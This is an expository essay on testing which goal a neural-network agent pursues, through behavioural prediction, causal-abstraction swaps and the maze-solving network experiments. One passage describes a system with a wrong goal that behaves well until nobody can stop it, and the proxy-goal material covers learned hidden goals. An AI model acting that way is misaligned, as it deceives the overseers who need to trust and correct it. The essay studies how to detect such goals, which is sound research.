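Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They don't reject such measures altogether, but they want researchers to state their modelling assumptions openly and to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with several agents. One reason is that the measure assumes a single agent. When two mice watch each other and move simultaneously, each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains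 a loop that the standard methods can't handle.

The score depends on the choice of model. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the tester lets the utility depend on the actions themselves, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. Scoring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would therefore tell us little. The score could also be misleadingly low if a system is strongly directed at something that nobody thought to include in the model.

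A score can depend on a choice and still be objective once someone has made the choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives this answer to the worry that goals are only an interpretation, and argues that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Decades earlier, Dennett similarly argued that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street without thinking about beliefs or desires. They would still miss something real, which is that a broker could have placed the same order with countless different finger movements and had the same effect on the market.

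This relative kind of objectivity is often enough for naming a proxy goal, because the tester wants to know which of two candidates, such as the cheese and the corner, better predicts the mouse's actions in a given set of mazes. Two testers who use the same candidates, variables and mazes will get the same answer, though they may still disagree about what the mouse will do in the next maze.

### How far past behaviour fixes future behaviour

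Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out a mathematical limit on that disagreement in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They ask what an observer can conclude about an agent's choices in a new environment after watching it in an old one, and they make assumptions that favour the observer. The agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. It is "grounded", meaning its model is right about the effects of every action in the old environment. The observer sees the utility that each action produced there, but can't see the model, which might still be wrong about situations that never came up.

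The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is either level 0 or level 1, and 40% of patients are naturally at level 1. All of these patients do well with treatment 1, contributing 0.4 to the overall success rate, and half do well with treatment 0, contributing 0.2. Now every patient starts taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

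Nothing changes for the 40% of patients who were already at level 1. The other 60% have never been at level 1, so the old data don't show how they would respond there. The AI could therefore expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% of all patients (if none of the 60% would do well) to 100% (if all of them would). For treatment 0, the range is 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the old data perfectly. In the first, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%, while in the second, treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

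In a case like this, where the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. For an action d\* and an alternative d, with success counted as Y = 1, the condition is

P(level 1 and Y = 1, under d) > P(level 1 and Y = 1, under d\*) + P(level 0, under d\*).

The last term is the share of patients whose response to d\* at level 1 is unknown. The smaller it is, the easier the condition is to meet, so predictions are safest when the new situation was already common. The second row of the table shows an invented variant in which 90% of patients are naturally at level 1.

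| Share of patients already at level 1 | Possible success rate, treatment 1 | Possible success rate, treatment 0 | Can the observer rule one out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | no |
| 90% (invented) | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 | yes, treatment 0 |

Bellot and colleagues prove that the general form of the condition is exact, so whenever it fails, there are models that fit all the data but lead to different choices. Watching an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, no matter how much old data there is.

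So far the observer has known the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy, its own notion of a healthy patient. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to real health, they can't use the AI's past behaviour to put any limit on what it will do. Knowing something about the relationship helps somewhat. In the original example, when the goal was known, the AI could expect treatment 1 to do worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4. If the AI's notion of health covers at least 90% of the patients who really do well, that limit rises to 0.64.

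A prediction may fail because of the agent's beliefs, even if its goal has been named correctly. When the cheese moves and the mouse still runs to the corner, it may want the corner, or it may want the cheese and believe that the cheese is in the corner. Both explanations fit the training mazes perfectly, so a tester who rejects "reach the cheese" is assuming that the mouse has registered the cheese's new position. The mouse's next actions might help distinguish the two. A mouse with a mistaken belief might start searching once it finds the corner empty, whereas a mouse that wants the corner should stay. But a network with no memory may not be able to search, so staying put wouldn't prove much about its goal.

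### Differences that never show

A behaviourist would reply that if two goal descriptions predict the same actions in every possible situation, they differ only in wording, and it makes no sense to ask which goal the agent really has. Dennett accepts this for beliefs and desires. When two interpretations of a person predict equally well, and better than any other, he thinks there is no further fact about which is correct.

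He expects such cases to be rare among people, because each additional piece of behaviour rules out some interpretations. He compares this to code-breaking, where, as John McCarthy noted, a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated decipherings. At the other extreme, a simple thermostat could regulate the water level in a tank if it were connected to different equipment, so little about the device ties its states to temperature. A mouse that can only go left or right is much more like the thermostat than like a person, so several descriptions of it may well pass every test.

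The behaviourist's reply is convincing about differences that could never show in behaviour, but most of the ties in this section involve differences that could. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the right-hand end" tie only while the cheese stays on the right. They predict different actions in a grid that the tester could have run but didn't, so they are different goals by the behaviourist's own standard. The behaviourist has to concede that the tests so far don't show which goal the mouse has, and that a goal's perfect score in those tests is weak evidence that it will predict the mouse's actions in other kinds of grid.

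The behaviourist can also use internal evidence to predict what an agent will do in untested situations. Dennett says that once the intentional strategy works on something, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. He treats it as an open empirical question whether the pattern in the behaviour has a matching pattern inside. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which variables its goal concerns in a way that holds up when the environment changes, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

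Internal evidence matters most when a tester can't safely create the situation that would distinguish one goal from another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goal may behave well when that is useful to it. If such a system would behave badly only once nobody could stop it, the behaviourist would agree that it has a different goal, but no one could run the test that shows this.

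## Swapping internal states: causal abstraction and the untrained networks that pass

Causal abstraction sets a demanding standard for what an edit to a network should show. Applied to goals, it treats a goal description as a small algorithm in which one variable holds the goal. The description counts as correct if replacing the network's internal state corresponding to that variable changes the agent's behaviour as the algorithm predicts.

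### A goal as a variable in an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a brain or a neural network to carry out a particular algorithm. Their examples are tasks such as comparing shapes, but "find the cheese, then move toward it" is an algorithm too. On their account, the network carries out the algorithm if edits to the network and matching edits to the algorithm have matching effects:

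τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

A tester can make an edit i to the network L, run the computation to the end, and use τ to translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Alternatively, the tester can translate i into the corresponding edit ω(i) to the algorithm H, then run the algorithm to the end. Both procedures should give the same answer. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out definitions of this kind for causal models in 2019, and Geiger and several co-authors adapted them to neural networks.

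A variable's counterpart can be a group of neurons. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two answers. If x₁ and x₂ represent the objects in the first pair, one hidden neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero only when the objects match, so together they are the counterpart of the variable "the first pair matches". Neither neuron is enough alone, because each is also zero when the objects differ in one direction.

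Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe can check only the first condition. A swap puts a wrong value into the state, and the network's behaviour then shows whether it relies on that value.

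### Swaps in a five-square corridor

The mouse and the numbers in this example are invented. The mouse lives in a corridor of squares numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and sees where it is and where the cheese is. The test has five steps.

1. Choose the algorithm. Here it sets a variable, *target location*, to the cheese's square. The mouse then moves right if the target's number is higher than its own square's, left if it is lower, and stays put if they are equal.
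2. Choose a map from activations to variables. Suppose the tester thinks that a block of eight activations in the middle layer holds the target location.
3. Pick a base input and a source input, run the network on the source, and record the block.
4. Run the network on the base input with the source's block pasted in.
5. Work out what the algorithm does on the base input when its target location comes from the source, and compare.

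Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps in which the two agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ network(base, block from source) = algorithm(base, target from source) ]

N is the number of swaps, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The table shows six swaps, with the mouse's ordinary move on each input in brackets.

| Swap | Base input | Source input | Predicted move after the swap | Actual move |
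|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mouse 3, cheese 5 (right) | mouse 1, cheese 2 (right) | left | left |
| 2 | mouse 3, cheese 1 (left) | mouse 5, cheese 4 (left) | right | right |
| 3 | mouse 2, cheese 5 (right) | mouse 5, cheese 3 (left) | right | left |
| 4 | mouse 4, cheese 5 (right) | mouse 2, cheese 1 (left) | left | left |
| 5 | mouse 2, cheese 1 (left) | mouse 3, cheese 4 (right) | right | right |
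| 6 | mouse 4, cheese 2 (left) | mouse 1, cheese 3 (right) | left | left |

The algorithm predicts five of the six moves, so its IIA is 0.83. Swap 1 is especially good evidence because the mouse moves right on both inputs, but moves left when the network combines the source's target (square 2) with the base's position (square 3). If the block carried only a direction of travel, the mouse would copy the source's move, which it does in three of the six swaps. If the block did nothing, the mouse would repeat its base move, which it does only in swap 6.

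The choice of swaps matters as much as the choice of mazes did in the prediction test. A tester who ran only swaps 4 and 5 would have given both "target location" and "direction of travel" perfect scores. The source inputs also have to place the cheese on different squares. Otherwise, "the target is the cheese" could tie with "the target is the right-hand end", as the two goals did in the grids.

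A successful swap shows that the mouse steers by this state. The name "reach the cheese" also depends on the algorithm's rule for setting the variable to the cheese's location. To make the mouse pursue another kind of object, a tester would need a variable for the kind of object, and this algorithm doesn't have one.

### Learning where the variable is

A tester rarely knows in advance which activations to swap, and there may be no block of neurons that holds only one variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the two-pairs task through ordinary training. No set of its neurons corresponded to a comparison, but rotating a layer's activations revealed a counterpart.

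Rotation here means a change of coordinates. A layer with two neurons has two activations, which give the position of a point on a plane. If someone turns the axes, each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, such as 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. The tester computes the new coordinates, swaps some of them, and turns the axes back:

edited activations = φ⁻¹( φ(base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(source) )

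φ is the map, and φ⁻¹ undoes it. It must be reversible, because the rest of the network can only work with activations in their original form.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and four co-authors devised, learns φ from examples. The tester decides how many coordinates each variable gets and generates many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the algorithm supplies the answer the network should give after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts φ, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that swaps produce those answers more often. The tester then measures IIA on pairs not used in the search.

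The search therefore looks for whatever map makes the algorithm pass. Restricting the map to a rotation limits how easily the search can pass an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear.

### Why an unrestricted map always passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, there is always a map that makes any algorithm for a task match any network. The proof needs five assumptions:

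- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output.
- The network is big enough to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
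- The network already gives the right answer on every input.

The corridor shows how the proof works. The mouse and the cheese can each be on any of five squares, so there are 25 inputs, which can be numbered from 1 to 25. Each input produces different activations, so a map can turn the activations into two new coordinates that both equal the input's number. The first coordinate serves as the counterpart of target location, since the input's number determines where the cheese is.

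On an ordinary run, the two coordinates hold the same number. After a swap, the first holds the source's number and the second holds the base's. There are 25 × 24 = 600 such mismatched pairs, and no ordinary run produces one. The person building the map can therefore choose which activations each mismatched pair turns back into. For each pair, they work out the algorithm's move and pick activations that make the network produce it, so IIA is 100%. They can't run out of activations, because uncountably many are suitable and there are only 600 pairs.

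In this construction, the map uses a list of 600 answers to combine the source's target with the base's position. The network only turns the chosen activations into a move, and it might never combine a target with a position this way on its own.

A different list would do the same for "direction of travel", which scored 3 out of 6 when the tester had to swap a fixed block. The algorithm then only has to agree with the network on ordinary runs. So with unrestricted maps and under these assumptions, the intervention criterion adds nothing to the prediction criterion, because every goal description that correctly predicts the unedited agent on the chosen inputs also passes the swap test on them.

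Geiger and colleagues trace this problem to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that a loose enough mapping would let ordinary physical objects count as running almost any program. Requiring the object's causal structure to match the program's was supposed to rule this out, but the theorem shows that this requirement is not enough without limits on the mapping.

### Untrained networks that pass

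The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that a search could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps built from reversible neural networks, which can be made more complex by adding layers, and compared them with linear maps.

The first experiment used the two-pairs task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved it more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately dropped substantially in the third layer. On their own, these results would give some information about where in the network the comparisons are available. With complex maps, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

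The larger experiment used language models from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies saved during training. In the indirect object identification task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model has to choose between the two names, and the right answer is Juana. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name.

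Sutter and colleagues trained each map on a million swaps in the model's middle layer. With complex maps, untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Only the two larger models can do the task after full training. The two smaller models had lower IIA after training than before.

These results are an experimental finding separate from the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They are arguably more worrying, because the algorithm passed on networks that fail at the task it is supposed to explain. A plausible reason is that an untrained network still preserves its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly gives different inputs different activations. The map can then extract the names and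 their order from those activations, and find edits that produce the required answer.

Some maps were too hard to learn. For the two-pairs network, the team also tried an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in one step. IIA stayed around 50%, about what guessing would give. The map never got above 55% on a training set of 1.28 million swaps, but it reached more than 99% on a set of 1,000. The team concluded that the map was probably too small for the complicated function the proof describes. The reversible networks learned the maps well for most of the algorithms tested, although Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are.

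### Simpler maps as training proceeds

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training, and it began to do the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. A map with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy.

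This suggests that the complexity of the simplest map that scores well is a better measure than IIA alone. If a linear map works on the trained network but an untrained copy needs an eight-layer map, training has probably put the variable into a form that the rest of the network can use. If both networks need the eight-layer map, the score is weak evidence of what the trained network learned.

But this is hard to turn into a pass mark. Earlier researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, because a complex enough probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to read. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy at several levels of complexity, but never settled on a standard. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps because their scores follow the model's performance, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes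 scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that they too may have learned part of the task.

### Several algorithms for one network

A successful swap test may not single out one description, even without contrived maps. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

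Some of these cases are harmless. In the two-pairs task, one algorithm compares both pairs separately, while another has a variable only for the first pair and does the rest in one step. Both can be true of the same network, since the second leaves out a detail that the first includes. Likewise, "reach the cheese" and "find the cheese, plan a route, then follow it" can both describe the same network.

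The harmful cases are those in which the algorithms predict different behaviour in untested situations. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple algorithm on every input but one. An algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, so by the formal definition it is the one the network carries out. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, perhaps because simple algorithms tend to predict more. For the mouse, this could mean preferring "reach the cheese" with an IIA of 0.95 to "reach the cheese, except from square 2" with an IIA of 1. That choice is a guess about how the mouse will behave in new corridors, and it can only be tested by running the mouse in them.

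### Edits that work through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues raised a different problem in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, editing a subspace (some of the coordinates of a layer after a change of axes) can alter behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the feature the tester had in mind.

An invented network with three activations, u, v and w, shows how this can happen. Both u and w are −1 when the cheese is on the left and +1 when it is on the right, while v is 0 on every ordinary input. The later layers don't use u. They compute w + 2v and move the mouse right if the result is positive and left if it is negative, so on ordinary inputs the direction depends only on w.

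Swapping w produces the predicted move every time. Suppose the search instead returns a coordinate that mixes u and v equally. The base has the cheese on the left, so its activations (u, v, w) are (−1, 0, −1). The source has it on the right, so its activations are (1, 0, 1). Swapping the mixed coordinate adds 1 to both u and v in the base, which gives (0, 1, −1). The later layers compute w + 2v = −1 + 2 = 1, and the mouse moves right, as predicted. The swap also works in the other direction, so this coordinate has an IIA of 100% too, even though it combines u, which the later layers ignore, with v, which never varies on ordinary inputs.

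The map in this example is linear and works on every input, so neither a ban on complex maps nor a test on new inputs would catch the mistake. The tester could catch it by holding v at 0 and repeating the swaps. Ordinary runs would stay the same, but swaps of the mixed coordinate would stop working. The edited activations are also a warning sign, because no ordinary input produces a v of 1.

The illusion can even support a wrong name. Suppose w is always +1, so the mouse goes right wherever the cheese is, while u still tracks which side the cheese is on. Swapping the mixed coordinate between inputs with the cheese on opposite sides then sends the mouse to the source's side every time. "Reach the cheese" would score 100% on those swaps even though the mouse ignores the cheese. A few unedited runs with the cheese on the left would expose the error, so reports should always give IIA alongside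 the description's accuracy on unedited runs.

Wu and colleagues, who include Geiger, replied to Makelov and colleagues. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply argues that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the edits, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The invented network supports the second point. Changing v does cause the mouse to turn, so v can be used to redirect the mouse, but this result is misleading about what ordinarily directs it.

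### Allowing only linear maps

The theorem needs maps of unlimited complexity, and Sutter and colleagues say that the problem doesn't arise if the maps must be linear. They also ran an experiment that shows how much this restriction can help. The task could be solved by two equivalent algorithms, just as "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". They trained a separate network to carry out each algorithm, so they knew which algorithm each one used. The table gives the IIA in the layer where they had placed the variables.

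| Algorithm trained into the network | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the rival | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | perfect | about 0.75 | almost no difference between the two |
| B and (A or C) | perfect | about 0.65 | perfect for both |

The test identified the right algorithm both times when the maps were linear, and could not distinguish the two algorithms when the maps were complex. This is the best evidence that restricting the map can help the test separate right descriptions from wrong ones. But the training method had assigned each variable its own set of neurons, so a linear map was bound to suit these networks. It might not suit an agent that learned its goal by accident.

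The restriction can lead a tester to reject the right name, because the swaps won't work if the network stores its target in a form that no linear map can isolate. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear representation and Geiger and colleagues count as a linear one with more than one dimension. The second reading seems more useful for swapping, since a circle lies in a plane and a tester can swap both of the plane's coordinates at once.

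Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but they describe small recurrent networks that do. These networks learned to repeat sequences of symbols, and stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude. The game-playing agents in research on proxy goals are also small networks trained from scratch, so the reassuring evidence from language models may not apply to them.

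### Testing the map on new targets

A map that has only memorized answers should fail on inputs that weren't used to train it, so a tester can also try the map on new inputs. The result depends on what is new about them. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not, and the untrained models passed. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the complex map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

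The equivalent test for a mouse is to hold out target locations. Testing new wall layouts with the cheese in familiar places would be like testing new sentences with familiar names. Suppose the search never used a source with the cheese on square 4. If pasting in the block from such a source still sends the mouse to square 4, the map probably captures how the network represents locations in general. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the search may have had too few locations to learn from.

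Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion and keep the permissive definition, because a tester could in principle use even a contrived map to control the network. But they deny that every match is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't observed, and an algorithm helps with that only if the network can apply it to new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the general method should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child can't, the original explanation was too broad.

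Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating causal variables with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. In one task, a model had to determine whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant changed the currency to Turkish lira. A model tended to answer correctly when it had correctly matched the new input to its existing algorithm.

This reply saves the goal name but gives up the idea that intervention is a stricter test that can replace prediction. The tester again needs unfamiliar situations, because a swap on familiar inputs is no longer enough. Unlike behaviour alone, the swap can still show that the mouse heads for square 4 because of a particular internal state, which gives the tester a reason to expect the same behaviour in corridors where that state works normally.

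### What a successful swap supports

A tester can also make a weaker claim that the existing evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many claims about networks go wrong because they need stronger evidence than the researchers collected. The paper sorts evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Its main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. The table applies the same distinctions to the corridor mouse.

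| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the cheese's square from a layer. | The cheese's location is readable there. | Whether the mouse uses it |
| Swapping a state changes the mouse's moves as predicted. | Editing this state redirects the mouse under the conditions tested. | Whether this state ordinarily directs the mouse, and whether the edit works elsewhere |
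| On one run where the mouse missed the cheese, an edit would have sent it there. | The edit would have changed that run. | Whether it would change any other run |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for single runs of a deterministic network in a simulator, since a tester can restore the starting state and rerun the network with the edit. Generalizing from that run to others is the hard part, as they also point out.

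Matching claims to evidence would have changed the conclusion about the untrained language models, though they would still have passed. Swaps through this map do change those models' answers as the algorithm predicts, but it doesn't follow that the models use the algorithm. This approach requires no extra experiments, but the claim it leaves may be too weak for someone who wants to know what an agent is pursuing.

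Joshi and colleagues also recommend stating which hypotheses the evidence can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A tester can likewise report every goal description that the runs and swaps so far have failed to separate. If "reach the cheese" and "reach the nearest food" have both survived, the tester should report both until a run with bread in the corridor separates them.

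## A maze-solving network given both tests

The mice in the grid and the corridor were hypothetical, but Mini and colleagues ran both tests on a real maze-solving network. They measured how well they could predict its route from the maze's layout, then edited its activations to send it somewhere else.

### The network and its decision squares

Langosco and colleagues had trained this network along with 14 others that differed only in where the cheese could appear. For network n, each training maze had its cheese on a random free square in the top-right n × n region. With n = 1, the cheese was always in the corner, and that network runs to the corner and never detours for cheese. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5.

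The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and computes a probability for each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes and earned 10 points each time it reached the cheese.

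The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path leads to the cheese and only one to the top-right corner. These two paths split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square.

### Predicting the choice from three distances

The team ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "corner" would be right at most 28.6% of the time. The intended goal therefore predicts the mouse's behaviour much better than the proxy goal does, even though researchers study this mouse because it misgeneralizes.

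To improve on "always cheese", Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₀ + w₁ × d(cheese, corner) + w₂ × steps(decision square, cheese) + w₃ × d(decision square, cheese)

Here p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, d is the straight-line distance between two places, and "steps" is the distance a mouse would have to walk. All three distances had negative weights in the fit, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of them is larger. On mazes held back from the fit, the formula was right 82.4% of the time on average, which cuts the mistakes from 28.6 to 17.6 per 100 mazes. No formula could get them all right, because the mouse picks its moves at random according to the network's probabilities.

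The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most, and accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes in their forum post. In one, the mouse takes a four-square detour to get the cheese. In the other, it doesn't take a two-square detour, even though the cheese is also visually closer, because this cheese is farther from the corner.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a more surprising influence. A mouse that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would respond to the number of steps, and walls can make a visually close piece of cheese a long walk away. But the two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate, and dropping either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. The team are more confident that the number of steps matters. An edit to the environment supports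 this. When they lengthened the walk to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to go for it.

In the analysis of 13 of the networks (n = 3 to 15), the distance from cheese to corner and the number of steps had negative weights in every network. The straight-line distance to the cheese had a negative weight in nine, no weight in three and a positive weight in one. Visual closeness may therefore matter to some of these mice and not to others, which is another reason for caution.

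### Which goal the predictions support

The regression supports a conditional description like "go to the cheese if it is close to the decision square and to the top-right corner, and otherwise go to the corner". Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

Only the part about the cheese got a proper test. The regression predicts whether the mouse reaches the cheese, so it treats all other runs alike. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In the maze generated from seed 0, which the team often use as an example, the unedited mouse tends to settle well below the top-right region when it doesn't go for the cheese.

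The team admit in the forum post that they had expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and so had dismissed cases like this as exceptions. They still think the agent has some kind of top-right goal, but they no longer think its goals are just a combination of "get cheese" and "go to the top-right region". This mistake is easy to make with the prediction criterion, because a tester who attributes every run to one of two candidate goals won't notice a third. "Follow corridors that lead up and right until they end" might explain the dead ends better than "go to the corner" does, and the tester could compare the two by recording where the mouse stops.

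Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, argued in the comments that the mouse can't have learned a single goal of the usual kind. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, training can't rule out "go to the corner". But when the cheese may be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, a mouse whose only goal is to reach the region would have no reason to look for the cheese once there. "Always go to the cheese" would earn all the reward, but the mouse doesn't always go to the cheese when it is outside the region. Turner concludes that the mouse learned several goals, each stronger in some situations. This is a central claim of shard theory, which describes how training shapes goals and which motivated the project.

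A mistaken belief could also explain much of this behaviour. A mouse that wants only cheese, but often fails to notice cheese far from the corner, would also reach that cheese less often. Behaviour in these mazes can't easily distinguish the two explanations, but the network's activations can at least show whether the network registers cheese far from the corner.

### Swapping the channels that track the cheese

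About halfway through the network, its 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that works like a coarse map of the image. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 whose pattern follows the cheese as it moves around the maze. Channel 55, for example, has positive values around the cheese and mostly negative values elsewhere. The network therefore seems to detect the cheese even in places where the mouse often ignores it, which counts against the idea that the network simply fails to detect it.

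To test whether the mouse uses these channels, the team replaced their activations with those from donor mazes. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should change the mouse's behavior only when the donor's cheese is somewhere else.

In 200 mazes, the team checked whether the swap changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square. The action changed in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the cheese location encoded in these channels affects the mouse's choice.

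The 40% is hard to interpret. Even a perfect result would be below 100%, because the donor's cheese may lie down the same branch as the original or in a place where the mouse would ignore it. The team also counted any change of action, whether or not the new action led towards the donor's cheese, so the figure isn't an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). However, they show individual mazes in which the mouse heads for the donor's cheese location when this is close to the corner and ignores it when it is far away.

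The 11% should have been zero. A second experiment, with a control, showed the same problem. The team measured how much a swap changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. These average changes are small, partly because at most squares the mouse has only one sensible way to go.

| Channels replaced | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
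|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the donor's cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the team predicted. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping these channels changed the mouse's behaviour more than swapping random ones did. Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they expected. They suggest they may have picked channels that strongly affect behaviour in general. That could explain why the effect was larger than for random channels, but not why the swap had any effect when the cheese was in the same place. These channels probably carry something besides the cheese's location, such as information about nearby walls.

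### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

The team then tried to set the mouse's target by hand. They picked a place in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55, and set that one activation to +5.5 at every step. The mouse often went to the chosen part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It still found its way around the walls, so the change had retargeted the network and not just disrupted it.

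The value of 5.5 is higher than the channel normally reaches, and the team chose it by trial and error on seed 0. An unnatural activation might work through a pathway that the network doesn't ordinarily use, as in the invented network where a swap activated an unused input. The donor swaps make this less likely here, because they use activations that the network produced on a real maze and can also send the mouse towards where the cheese was in the donor maze.

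To measure how well retargeting works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated a normalised path probability. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path from the start to the target:

P = ( π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(a_t) )^(1/t)

π(a₁) is the probability that the mouse makes the first correct move when it is on the first square, and t is the number of moves. If a path has three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and the cube root of that is 0.71. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable.

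In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per move was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each. These averages are not the share of targets the mouse reached. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so twice as often, 2.6% of the time. The mouse can also take a wrong turn and come back. The probabilities also differ widely between squares.

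Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The team infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside these 11 channels. Another possible reason is that a hand-made pattern is a poor copy of what real cheese produces. In either case, editing these channels gives only partial control over the mouse's behaviour.

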